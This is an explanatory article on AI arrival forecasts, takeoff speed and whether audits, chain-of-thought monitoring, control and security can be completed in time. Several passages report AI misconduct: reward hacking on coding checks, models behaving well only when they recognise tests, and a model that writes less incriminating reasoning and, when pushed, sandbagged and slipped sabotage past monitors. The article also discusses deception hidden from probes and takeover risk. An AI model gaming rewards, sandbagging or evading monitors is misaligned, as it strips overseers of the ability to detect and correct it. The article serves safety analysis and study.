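# How AI timeline assumptions shape views on the feasibility of safety measures

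## What are AI timelines, takeoff and alignment difficulty, and where do estimates stand?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Careful forecasters give a probability distribution over dates, such as a 25% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. The level they most often forecast is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most knowledge work as well as people do, though nearly every forecaster defines it a little differently. Superhuman AI means AI that is clearly better than the best human experts in nearly all fields.

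People who disagree about the danger of advanced AI often disagree first about when AGI will arrive and how long it will take to get from roughly human-level AI to superhuman AI. Takeoff is the period of rapid progress between those two levels. It is fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years. Alignment difficulty is how much new knowledge, work and time people would need to make superhuman AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

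The date AGI arrives does not determine the length of the gap between AGI and superhuman AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the writer Scott Alexander gives a separate distribution for each. He puts a 25% chance on AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. For the gap, he puts a 25% chance on less than one year and a 25% chance on more than ten. Under his estimates, AGI could arrive in 2027 and be followed by a decade of human-level systems before superhuman AI arrives in 2037. AGI could also arrive in 2034 and be followed by superhuman AI in 2035, two years sooner than in the first scenario. Alexander does see the two quantities as related. He names recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the research that produces better AI) as a reason to expect both an earlier AGI and a shorter gap, and shortages of computing power as a reason to expect a later AGI and a longer gap.

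### Alignment and the basic safety practices

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, including when nobody is watching it. Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs and discouraging others, rather than by writing goals into it directly. They judge the result mostly by the model's behavior, because nobody can yet read its goals reliably from its internal workings.

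A model can therefore do well in tests and badly later. Tests cover a limited range of situations, and a habit that produced good behaviour in those may produce different behaviour in new ones. Some models also find ways to earn the reward without doing the task, which Alexander notes in many current systems. A model may also be able to tell a test from real use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as increasingly common and warns that dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. A model whose goals differed from its developers' would have a reason to behave well in the tests it recognised.

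Alignment difficulty has no unit and no benchmark, so people argue about it from indirect evidence. Alexander gives two reasons to think alignment is hard. Human-like values are a tiny fraction of the values a system could have, and training covers only some of the situations a model will meet. As reasons for optimism, he notes that language models seem friendly so far and already contain a good deal of knowledge about human values. He also cites experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model towards one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it behave worse in general. If bad traits occur together, good ones may too, and training that instils a few of them might also produce the rest. He considers himself more optimistic than most people who think about AI safety, and admits that this is probably because he does not understand the techniques well enough to see their flaws.

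Developers have basic safety practices for catching failures of this kind. They test a model for dangerous abilities before release, run alignment audits to look for unintended goals, and monitor the model once people are using it. They also protect it against theft, let outsiders review the evidence, and stay ready to delay a release if the results are bad. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, and most such efforts remain voluntary.

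Each of these measures requires a developer to give up some speed, money or performance, and this loss is called the safety tax. A developer's lead time is how far it is ahead of its nearest rival, which determines how long it can slow down before the rival overtakes it. Some plans also include a handoff, in which AI systems take over the work of making their successors safe. These measures and plans are meant to reduce takeover risk, the probability that AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes.

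### METR's time horizon

Many arrival forecasts rely on a measurement by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. To calculate it, researchers time human experts on many tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success changes with the human time a task takes, and find the task length at which that chance is 50% (Fox, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*). A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work, not to how long the model runs. By 2026 the tasks had become too short to measure the models well. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026). In May METR put an early version of Anthropic's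 Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and called any measurement above 16 hours with those tasks unreliable. On 20 November METR published results from a new set that includes far longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports, citing The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finishes tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

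That second-hand figure needs care. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) themselves caution, in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One difficulty is that the estimate depends on the kind of task and on how often the model must succeed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon will be years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but more like hours or days at 90% reliability.

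AI seems to do worse on research that calls for judgment than on benchmarks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeed at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Those rates are far below what a benchmark horizon of a week would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes that METR's chart, and forecasts based on it, badly overstate what AI can do in real research. His case is strong on current ability but weaker on the trend, because OpenAI's estimates were 23% and 13% in March, which means estimated success at least doubled in seven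 months.

### When forecasters expect AGI

Current forecasts give dates for several different milestones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, follows the automation of AI research in stages. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, covers two later stages. The superhuman AI researcher arrives when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

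Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses a stricter definition. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) gives it as AI that outperforms a top-10% professional on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that he would test for it by training a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) gives his latest dates.

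| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Condition or timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated coder | Medians, with 10th to 90th percentiles: Kokotajlo November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030); Halstead January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050); Lifland January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
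| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | No catastrophe such as nuclear war, no international pause |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, in Lee | The institute's AGI | Median 2050 | Survey of April and May 2026; assumes AGI arrives before 2100 |
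| Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | Interview of October 2026 |

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario whose title many readers took as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later, as happens when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. The group's forecasts moved earlier during 2026. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

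By August the group wanted an alternative to METR's horizon, because nobody could say what horizon an automated coder would need. It preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

uplift after *t* months − 1 = (uplift today − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time in months.

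Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The starting value is the weakest input. An Anthropic staff survey put uplift at 4, which would move the date to September 2027. A METR study measured at most 1.2, which would move it to about May 2029, though METR thinks its result is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

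The November update went much further, mainly because of a report METR published on 5 November. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this meant a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4% in even their most aggressive model. They reran the model, keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They acknowledge that they published in haste, and they could not determine why the earlier model had been wrong.

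Outsiders cannot check the evidence behind that revision. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data as proprietary. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi welcomes the shift towards earlier dates but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

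Hassabis has moved in the same direction. In December 2025 he said AGI was five to ten years away, in May 2026 he said roughly 2030, and in October he said 2028 or 2029. He has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously, which is a reason to give his dates less weight as forecasts. Still, people who expected fast progress have been more accurate recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters were much too slow, AI experts were somewhat too slow, and company leaders were slightly too fast. But 18 months of near-term predictions is weak evidence for anyone's AGI date.

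### Why the dates do not line up

Kokotajlo's November 2027 is a date for an automated coder, while the expert panel's 2050 is for a system that outperforms top professionals on 90% of non-physical tasks. A company could have the first long before anyone has the second, so the gap of more than twenty years doesn't measure how much the forecasters disagree. The panel also answered months before METR's November report. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down, while Alexander's assume no international pause. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before AI could no longer be stopped, so his dates would be later if they included that possibility.

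Some estimates can still be compared. Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, while Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI, as he defines it, by 2027, even though his milestone is easier. They disagree, but their forecasts are related, since Alexander says that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and sides with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's. Lifland and Kokotajlo reach different dates using the same model. An AI Futures Project account attributes much of their disagreement, beyond the explicit inputs, to intuition about how far progress in coding agents will take AI.

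Some forecasts are too vague to compare with others. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but, as Lee points out, gives no definition that anyone could use to score the prediction a year later.

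## Which safety practices do the more optimistic risk estimates rely on?

Someone who expects AGI within a few years can still think the risk is modest if they expect developers to notice and correct a misaligned model in time. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates that the risk is much lower with companies' current safety work than with ordinary commercial incentives alone. Estimates like his depend on what people at AI companies will do before superhuman AI arrives, and on how long that work takes. Several researchers have written plans for this work, most of which use existing methods.

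### Plans that use roughly today's methods

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research asked what an AI company should do if it expected AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of three months at most. He assumed that nobody would stop racing, that governments would change little, and that safety researchers would have only improved versions of their existing tools.

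On those assumptions, he named two minimum requirements. The company must protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run a stolen model without the company's safeguards. And the first AI that greatly speeds up research must not be scheming successfully, which would mean getting away with pretending to share its developers' goals while working towards others. If people can trust that AI, they can use it to help align its successors.

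Hobbhahn sorted the work into two layers, the first of which he considers indispensable. In that layer, developers should keep building models whose written reasoning people can read, and use automated monitors to check that reasoning and the models' actions. They should also restrict what a model could do if it turned out to be hostile, study when and why models scheme, test whether these defences work, and secure the weights. The second layer contains better training methods, research into models' internal workings, more openness about safety plans, and a company culture that puts safety first. He doubts that a company on a short timeline could build such a culture, and would settle for leaders who agree in advance on what evidence would make them pause and then look for it.

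He admits that the plan is not fully consistent, since a company that refuses to wait more than three months might also refuse to pay extra for readable reasoning. One commenter added that the plan leaves out governments, which might act even on a short timeline if officials saw convincing demonstrations of danger.

Sam Bowman's checklist of September 2024 covers a longer span. Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, was giving his own view rather than company policy. The checklist divides the future into three periods: before AI can replace people in all remote work, after it can, and after it becomes broadly superhuman. Most of the entries fall in the first period, and none fall in the third because he expects events by then to move too fast for anyone to recover from a major error.

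Bowman wanted tests for each level of danger to be ready by the time models reached the level below, since a good test takes many attempts to build. He expected progress in the second period to be so quick that developers would have to assess every significant advance with fast, mostly automatic tests. Before that period ends, developers must also have solved alignment for superhuman systems or found another way to rule out a catastrophic loss of control. He thought superhuman systems might follow within a few months or years. thezvi objected that much of Bowman's checklist amounts to doing the safety work carefully, without explaining how anyone would solve alignment.

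Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length on AI strategy, lists four measures that he thinks would each lower the risk somewhat even if the others went badly: alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, AI companies that are both successful and careful, and protection against theft. He calls the list a playbook rather than a plan. He also thinks a careful company several months ahead of its rivals could use human-level AI to do a large amount of safety research.

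The scenario Alexander considers most likely describes how such efforts might succeed. Automated researchers about as good as the best humans arrive in the early 2030s and work mainly on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Some misbehave, and people argue about whether they are scheming or merely faulty. Researchers never fully understand the models, but they develop very good probes, small detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Developers then train models not to set off the probes, which sometimes removes the deception and sometimes teaches the model to hide it better.

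In this scenario the probes stay ahead, with help from other techniques and some luck. The scenario also allows years for the work, because Alexander places AGI in 2031 and vastly superhuman AI in the late 2030s. He thinks a strong alignment team with years to work would lower the risk much more than a weak team in a hurry. Hobbhahn relies on similar tools but assumes far less time, since his plan is for a company that would allow three months of delay.

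### Reading a model's reasoning

The main defence in Hobbhahn's plan is to monitor the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many current models write out before they answer or act. He considers it lucky that they do this, because a person or a second model can read those steps and look for bad intentions. To keep the steps readable, Hobbhahn would accept up to twice the cost in ordinary uses and up to five times in high-stakes ones. Probes are far cheaper, and he thinks developers could run thousands at almost no extra cost. Most of the effort goes into collecting good examples and setting thresholds so that the monitors catch real problems without constant false alarms.

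In September 2026 OpenAI reported that this defence had weakened. Its technical documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, records a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra controls its written reasoning better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol does, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and get some sabotage tasks past the monitors.

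OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and most of the worrying evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. In a separate set of more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That result is less reassuring if the flags came partly from the chain of thought, because monitors have less to flag when a model writes less about its intentions. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

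Gizmodo reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues had already co-written a paper in 2025 that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". Astra uses looped transformers, a design in which a model passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work without writing anything down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

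If models' reasoning stopped being readable, Hobbhahn's plan was for developers to rely mainly on restricting what an untrusted model can reach and do, with monitoring as the backup. But he thought this would take roughly a hundred times the work Redwood Research had been doing on it, and that the companies would have to apply it to their most advanced systems.

### One audit cycle

An alignment audit can use the chain of thought but does not have to depend on it. In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, published in 2025, repeated audits are the main defence for the first systems with human-expert abilities. The idea is that developers may be unable to predict whether a training method will produce an aligned model, but can probably find out afterwards whether it has. One cycle could go like this:

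1. Train: the developer takes a general model and trains it further to be helpful, honest and harmless.
2. Audit: at several points, staff examine the model with many methods at once. They look at its internal workings, prompt it outside its usual role as an assistant, and try to provoke bad behaviour.
3. Find a fault: suppose the model has learned to pass automatic checks on coding tasks without solving the problems.
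4. Diagnose: staff read the training logs, search the training data and test versions of the model saved at different stages, to find out when the cheating began and what rewarded it.
5. Rewind: they go back to a version saved before the fault appeared.
6. Retrain: they correct the reward or remove the bad data, and train again from that version.
7. Audit again: if warning signs remain, staff return to diagnosis. If the model passes, the company releases it gradually and keeps monitoring it, and a serious warning sign at that stage also sends staff back to diagnosis.

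Anthropic gives a limited example from its own work. When it tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it found cheating of this kind on coding tasks, and changes to the training partly fixed it.

Anthropic does not give a duration for any of these steps, but simple arithmetic shows why the time available matters. Suppose a company has *T* weeks before competition forces it to release the model or move on to the next one. The first round of training and auditing takes *a* weeks, and each repair, from diagnosis to the next audit, takes *c* weeks. Then:

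number of repairs = (*T* − *a*) / *c*, rounded down.

If, for illustration, *a* and *c* are both four weeks, a company with a year has time for twelve repairs, one with six months has time for five, one with twelve weeks for two, and one with six weeks for none. AI assistance could shorten diagnosis, but each repair would still take at least as long as retraining and auditing.

The number of repairs a company needs depends on how hard alignment is. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at training produces an aligned model, and let *q* be the chance that a misaligned model passes every audit. Assume that aligned models always pass and that each attempt is independent of the last. The first model to pass is then misaligned with probability

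(1 − *p*)*q* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

When alignment is hard, the company needs more attempts and can trust the final result less. If *q* is 1% and half of all attempts succeed, the company needs about two attempts on average, and the model that passes has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in twenty succeeds, the company needs about 17 attempts on average, and the chance of misalignment rises to 16%.

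Real attempts are not independent. Developers learn from each fault, which should raise *p*. But they also keep only the versions that pass the audits, so over many cycles they may select a model that is good at passing them, which raises *q*. Anthropic thinks that a developer with a full set of excellent and varied checks might run thousands of cycles with the checks still working, while one with only two or three could by chance get a model that evades them within a few cycles. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that using a monitor's verdicts to train a model could lead it to hide bad behaviour rather than stop. Alexander expects the probes to detect bad behaviour despite this pressure to hide it.

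Anthropic also expects the audits to become unreliable once AI is well beyond human level, because such a system might find ways around them that no human tester had thought of.

### How long the practices take

The table below lists the main practices in these plans. "None found" means the plans give no duration for that practice.

| Practice | What it does | How long it takes | When developers can prepare it | Cost in speed or money |
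|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Show what harm a model could do | None found; Bowman expects many attempts at building each test | Build the tests early, then run them on each new model | Release waits for the results |
| Alignment audits and retraining | Find unintended goals and correct them | None found | Build the tools early; the audit itself needs the new model | Each repair may waste much of an expensive training run, according to Anthropic |
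| Readable reasoning | Lets people and monitors follow a model's thinking | None found | Before training, when developers choose the model's design | Hobbhahn would accept 2 times the cost in ordinary uses and 5 times in high-stakes ones |
| Monitoring | Catches bad behaviour in use | None found | Develop on current models, then adjust for each new one | Almost nothing for simple probes, according to Hobbhahn; "significant compute cost" for OpenAI's monitoring of Astra |
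| Restrictions on untrusted models | Limit the harm a misaligned model could do | None found | Practise on current models | Bowman expects that engineers' time would still limit the pace of work |
| Security against theft | Keeps weights away from people who would remove the safeguards | More than 2–3 years for the highest standard, according to Hobbhahn | Years ahead | At the highest level, severe restrictions on most researchers' work, according to Bowman |
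| Early access for security staff | Lets them use a new model to strengthen the company's defences | About 3 months, according to Hobbhahn | Needs the new model | Up to 3 months if release would otherwise be immediate |
| Outside review | Checks the developer's evidence | None found | Draft the arguments and choose reviewers early; the final review needs the new model | Release waits for the verdict |
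| Readiness to pause | Gives developers time to fix what they find | At most 3 months in Hobbhahn's plan; no fixed limit in Bowman's | Prepare finances and agree on the evidence early | Development or release stops |
| A settled science of alignment | Would show in advance whether a training method works | Possibly many years, according to Anthropic | Early | Too slow for these plans to wait for |

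The plans give durations for only a few of the practices, and those are estimates rather than measurements. Nobody estimates how long a full audit and repair would take, although the case for catching a misaligned model in time depends on it. Any claim about whether a year between human-level and superhuman AI would be enough therefore relies on a guess at one of the most important numbers.

Developers can build most of the tools while models are still fairly safe. But a clean audit of today's model is weak evidence about a more capable successor, so they have to run the final checks on the dangerous system. They have to do almost all the security work before that system exists. Bowman would require protection against the most capable state attackers only in his second period. A commenter replied that developers need it as soon as AI makes their research more than five times as productive,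 because the weights would already be an obvious target. If the commenter is right and Hobbhahn's estimate holds, a company that waits until its models are clearly dangerous will start too late.

### Does every step have to work?

Michael Dickens, in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, argues that most safety plans are chains in which each step works only if some condition holds. He took Google's April 2025 plan, written by Shah and colleagues, as his example because he considered it the best that any leading AI company had published. He listed eight conditions:

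- AI improves fairly predictably, without very large jumps.
- Once new abilities appear, there is enough time to work out how to make them safe.
- Google or somebody else can tell which level of ability is dangerous.
- Tests reveal dangerous abilities where they exist.
- Developers can align the AI that helps with alignment research, or can easily spot its misalignment, or can use it safely without aligning it.
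- Google gives enough computing power to alignment research rather than to something more profitable.
- An AI capable enough to solve alignment is not itself a threat to human survival.
- An AI below superhuman level can solve alignment at all.

Dickens argues that the plan fails if any one of its eight conditions is false. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. At 95% each, they would all hold 66% of the time. These percentages are illustrative, and the conditions are not independent. For instance, if AI improves gradually, developers will probably also find it easier to recognise dangerous abilities.

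The calculation also treats a failed condition as a failed outcome, which is too strict for much of the plan. Shah and colleagues propose training an aligned model and, in case that fails, monitoring the model and limiting its access to prevent serious harm. Google can therefore fail to align the model and still avoid disaster. Dickens credits the plan for this and also notes that the condition about the AI used for alignment research offers three ways to succeed.

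Overlapping checks can provide a lot of protection even when each is mediocre. If a developer uses six checks that each miss 30% of misaligned models, and the misses are independent, fewer than one misaligned model in a thousand gets past all six. Anthropic relies on this reasoning when it argues that half a dozen imperfect methods should be enough for early human-level systems. Alexander similarly argues that misalignment would have to survive every one of the many ways people might catch or correct it.

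That protection shrinks when the checks fail for the same reason. If 5% of misaligned models can recognise tests and behave well in all of them, at least 5% will get through however many such tests the developer adds. The decline in readable reasoning is one such shared weakness, because Anthropic expects the chain of thought to make several of its methods more effective. To find others, Anthropic wants researchers who know all the checks to build deliberately misaligned models and try to get them past those checks. Hobbhahn wants experiments on whether monitors that read a model's text fail in the same cases as probes that read its internal activity.

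A shortage of time would also weaken both of Google's lines of defence. Shah and colleagues assume that AI's abilities grow gradually as developers add computing power and research effort, but they set no limit on how fast this happens in calendar time. They accept that automated research could leave people "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react. Developers might then have a series of intermediate models to learn from, but only days or weeks to study each one. Google responds by favouring safeguards that it can add quickly to existing training methods, and by letting AI take over some of the safety work.

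Dickens wants companies to publish what they would do if a step in their main plan failed. He also suggests that governments require them to have different plans for different takeoff speeds.

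## Would a short gap before superhuman AI leave time for those practices?

The argument that a short gap would leave too little time for the basic safety practices has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers can learn to make very dangerous AI safe only by studying models that are almost as dangerous.
2. That study takes calendar time, because each round of training, auditing and repair has to finish before the next can start.
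3. The gap between roughly human-level AI and superhuman AI may be shorter than the study takes.
4. Therefore the practices will be missing when developers need them.

A short inequality shows what the disagreement is about. Let *w* be the months of study that developers need, *h* the months of useful study they get from weaker models before human-level AI arrives, and *g* the length of the gap in months. The practices are ready in time if

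*w* ≤ *h* + *g*.

The argument assumes that *h* is close to zero, that nobody lengthens *g* by pausing, and that *w* is fixed. However, AI that does some of the research might shorten *w*.

### What developers can learn from weaker models

Developers can do most of the preparation while their models are still fairly safe, so *h* is not zero. The premise is stronger as a claim about whether the lessons carry over.

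The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, thinks there won't be time for many of those practices. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that many of the important alignment problems for superhuman AI do not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. Developers would then have to solve those problems on their first attempt with a dangerous system, with little time to experiment. MIRI also expects AI to spend little time at the level of the best human scientists. It cites the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

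Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, objected in the comments that this leaves out a period that could change the outcome. If AI about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and computer security existed for several years before anything far better, the danger would be much more obvious to everyone. Researchers could study when models start to scheme and which remedies work, and use the models for research and for defence against later ones. Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 35%, and thought takeover looked about three times less likely with a three-year window.

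One of the essay's editors replied that most of its points also hold for slow takeoffs, though he was only 70% confident. Shlegeris thought one point did not hold for slow takeoffs, the claim that developers would have little time to learn by trial and error.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, answered with an analogy. A city that raises a dragon can practise on it while it is small, but the methods that worked then must still work once the dragon is strong enough to burn the city down, whether it takes a day or a decade to grow. In an example with invented numbers, he said two dozen things change by the time people can no longer survive an AI's failures. Developers notice twelve from early signs and find six more by looking for them. The remaining six take them by surprise, a third of their tested solutions fail, and everyone dies.

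Shlegeris replied that the outcome depends on which things change, since a model might start to scheme at one level of ability and become able to overpower humanity at another. If scheming starts much earlier, developers can study it in models too weak to do great harm. If it starts much later, they will first have very capable models that are not scheming and can help them. The danger comes when scheming and the ability to take over arrive close together, and he accepted that very rapid progress makes this more likely in calendar time.

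Another commenter noted that safeguards can back each other up, so it may be enough if two-thirds of them survive the surprises. A third compared the problem to a satellite that engineers can test only in "test mode" but must launch in "launch mode", which runs different software. A capable model may be able to detect whether it has a real opportunity to take over, which would make the test unlike the event it is meant to predict.

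Neither Shlegeris nor Yudkowsky offered measurements, and Shlegeris described his own arguments as plausible rather than robust. Yudkowsky thinks two extra years would not save a company such as Anthropic, so in his view a short gap makes a hopeless plan only slightly worse. The length of the gap matters far more to someone who, like Shlegeris, thinks the practices could succeed with enough time.

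### Can each model be safer than the last?

The lessons are more likely to carry over if each new model differs only a little from the one before. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, made this point in an exchange with Kokotajlo about the *AI 2027* scenario. He expected several companies to release models in quick succession, without dramatic differences between versions, though he agreed that a single company developing AI in secret, with no competitors, would be dangerous. He argued that each version should also be better aligned than the last if developers do their job properly.

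Kokotajlo answered that developers can only improve what they can detect. Their tests catch some kinds of misalignment and miss others, so each generation may score better while the faults that the tests miss get worse. He gave as a reason that early language models mostly play whatever character the prompt suggests, which he considers fairly harmless, but that companies' increasingly heavy training on reward distorts that character in ways nobody chose.

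GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it is for outsiders to settle the question. It was flagged for misbehaviour less often, as Barak would predict, but its reasoning is also harder to read, which could let the hidden faults that worry Kokotajlo escape notice. A short gap makes his worry more serious. If a new model arrives every two months, a one-year gap contains about six generations, and developers have two months per model to find the faults that their existing tests miss.

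### How long the work would take

Nobody has a good estimate of *w*, but the alignment researcher John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth, estimated part of it in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022). He claimed that implementing the best alignment idea available at any given time, running some basic tests and deploying it would take about 18 months. He thought the true figure was probably under six months and called 18 an upper bound that allows for the usual delays. He said that when a competent team takes longer than that on a software project, it has usually run into an unsolved research problem.

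That last remark means his estimate covers only putting an existing idea into practice. Finding an idea that works for superhuman AI could take much longer. Still, a one-year gap would leave time for about two attempts if each took six months, but not for even one if it took as long as his upper bound.

Wentworth used the estimate to argue that arrival dates rarely affect what alignment researchers should do. If takeoff is more than 18 months away, they should look for better ideas and a deeper understanding of the problem. If it is closer, they should put the best available idea into practice. That choice is the same whether takeoff is 10, 30 or 100 years away. For recruiting and training new researchers, he set the cutoff at about five years.

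A commenter objected that the delay is not fixed. On a short timeline, a company could shorten it by paying engineers to start building the best current alignment idea into its production models at once. On a long timeline, the same work might be wasted because better ideas would replace it. Wentworth replied that timelines then matter only when the time until takeoff could be about as short as the delay, and that shortening the delay would also shorten the period in which timelines matter. His rule still holds, but a company that fears a short gap can usefully reduce *w* before the gap begins.

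Another commenter, Daniel Paleka, thought dates matter because they indicate what kind of system will be dangerous first. Methods for reading the internals of today's models might fail completely on a different design. Wentworth agreed that the design matters a great deal, but said researchers should study that question directly instead of inferring the answer from a date.

Wentworth's rule has different implications now than in 2022, when most forecasters were very confident that takeoff was more than 18 months away. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher before May 2028, which is 18 months after November 2026. By his reasoning, anyone who takes that forecast seriously should already be putting current ideas into practice.

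Developers could also lengthen the gap by slowing down, as the leading company does in an alternative ending to *AI 2027*. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project explained that the company has only a few months' lead, too little to test properly whether its new approach has worked. In the story, it happens to have worked. The writers also tried to write an ending in which two or three months were not enough and the world secured more time, but they could not think of political decisions that seemed realistic. Their happier ending therefore depends on *w* being a matter of months.

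### Estimates of the gap

Alexander measures the gap from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though different fields may have different systems. He expects a fairly short gap mainly because AI has gone from below a child's level to expert level within a few years in many areas, and the distance from expert to genius looks smaller. He adds that chess and Go programs went from first beating professionals to beating everyone in only a few years.

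The length of the gap in those games depends on where the count begins. A commenter under *The Problem* who largely defended its argument counted from the first programs that could play at a roughly human level and got about eight years for Go and forty for chess. A forecaster who counts from when programs became "useful at all" will therefore find much longer gaps than one who counts from when they reached a "professional" level.

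The AI Futures Project measures the gap from an earlier point, the automated coder, to superintelligence. It defines a superintelligent system as one that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives both a simulation's output and the forecasts its builders made after adjusting for what the simulation leaves out. Lifland, one of the builders, forecast a shorter gap than the simulation's, mainly because the simulation omits the automation of chip production and of the wider economy.

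| Forecast | The gap starts with | The gap ends with | Estimated length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | 25% under 1 year, 50% under 4, 75% under 10 |
| Alexander, same essay | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | The point at which people could no longer stop an AI bent on eliminating them | 25% under 3 years, 50% under 10, 75% under 50 |
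| AI Futures Project's simulation, with Lifland's inputs | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 |
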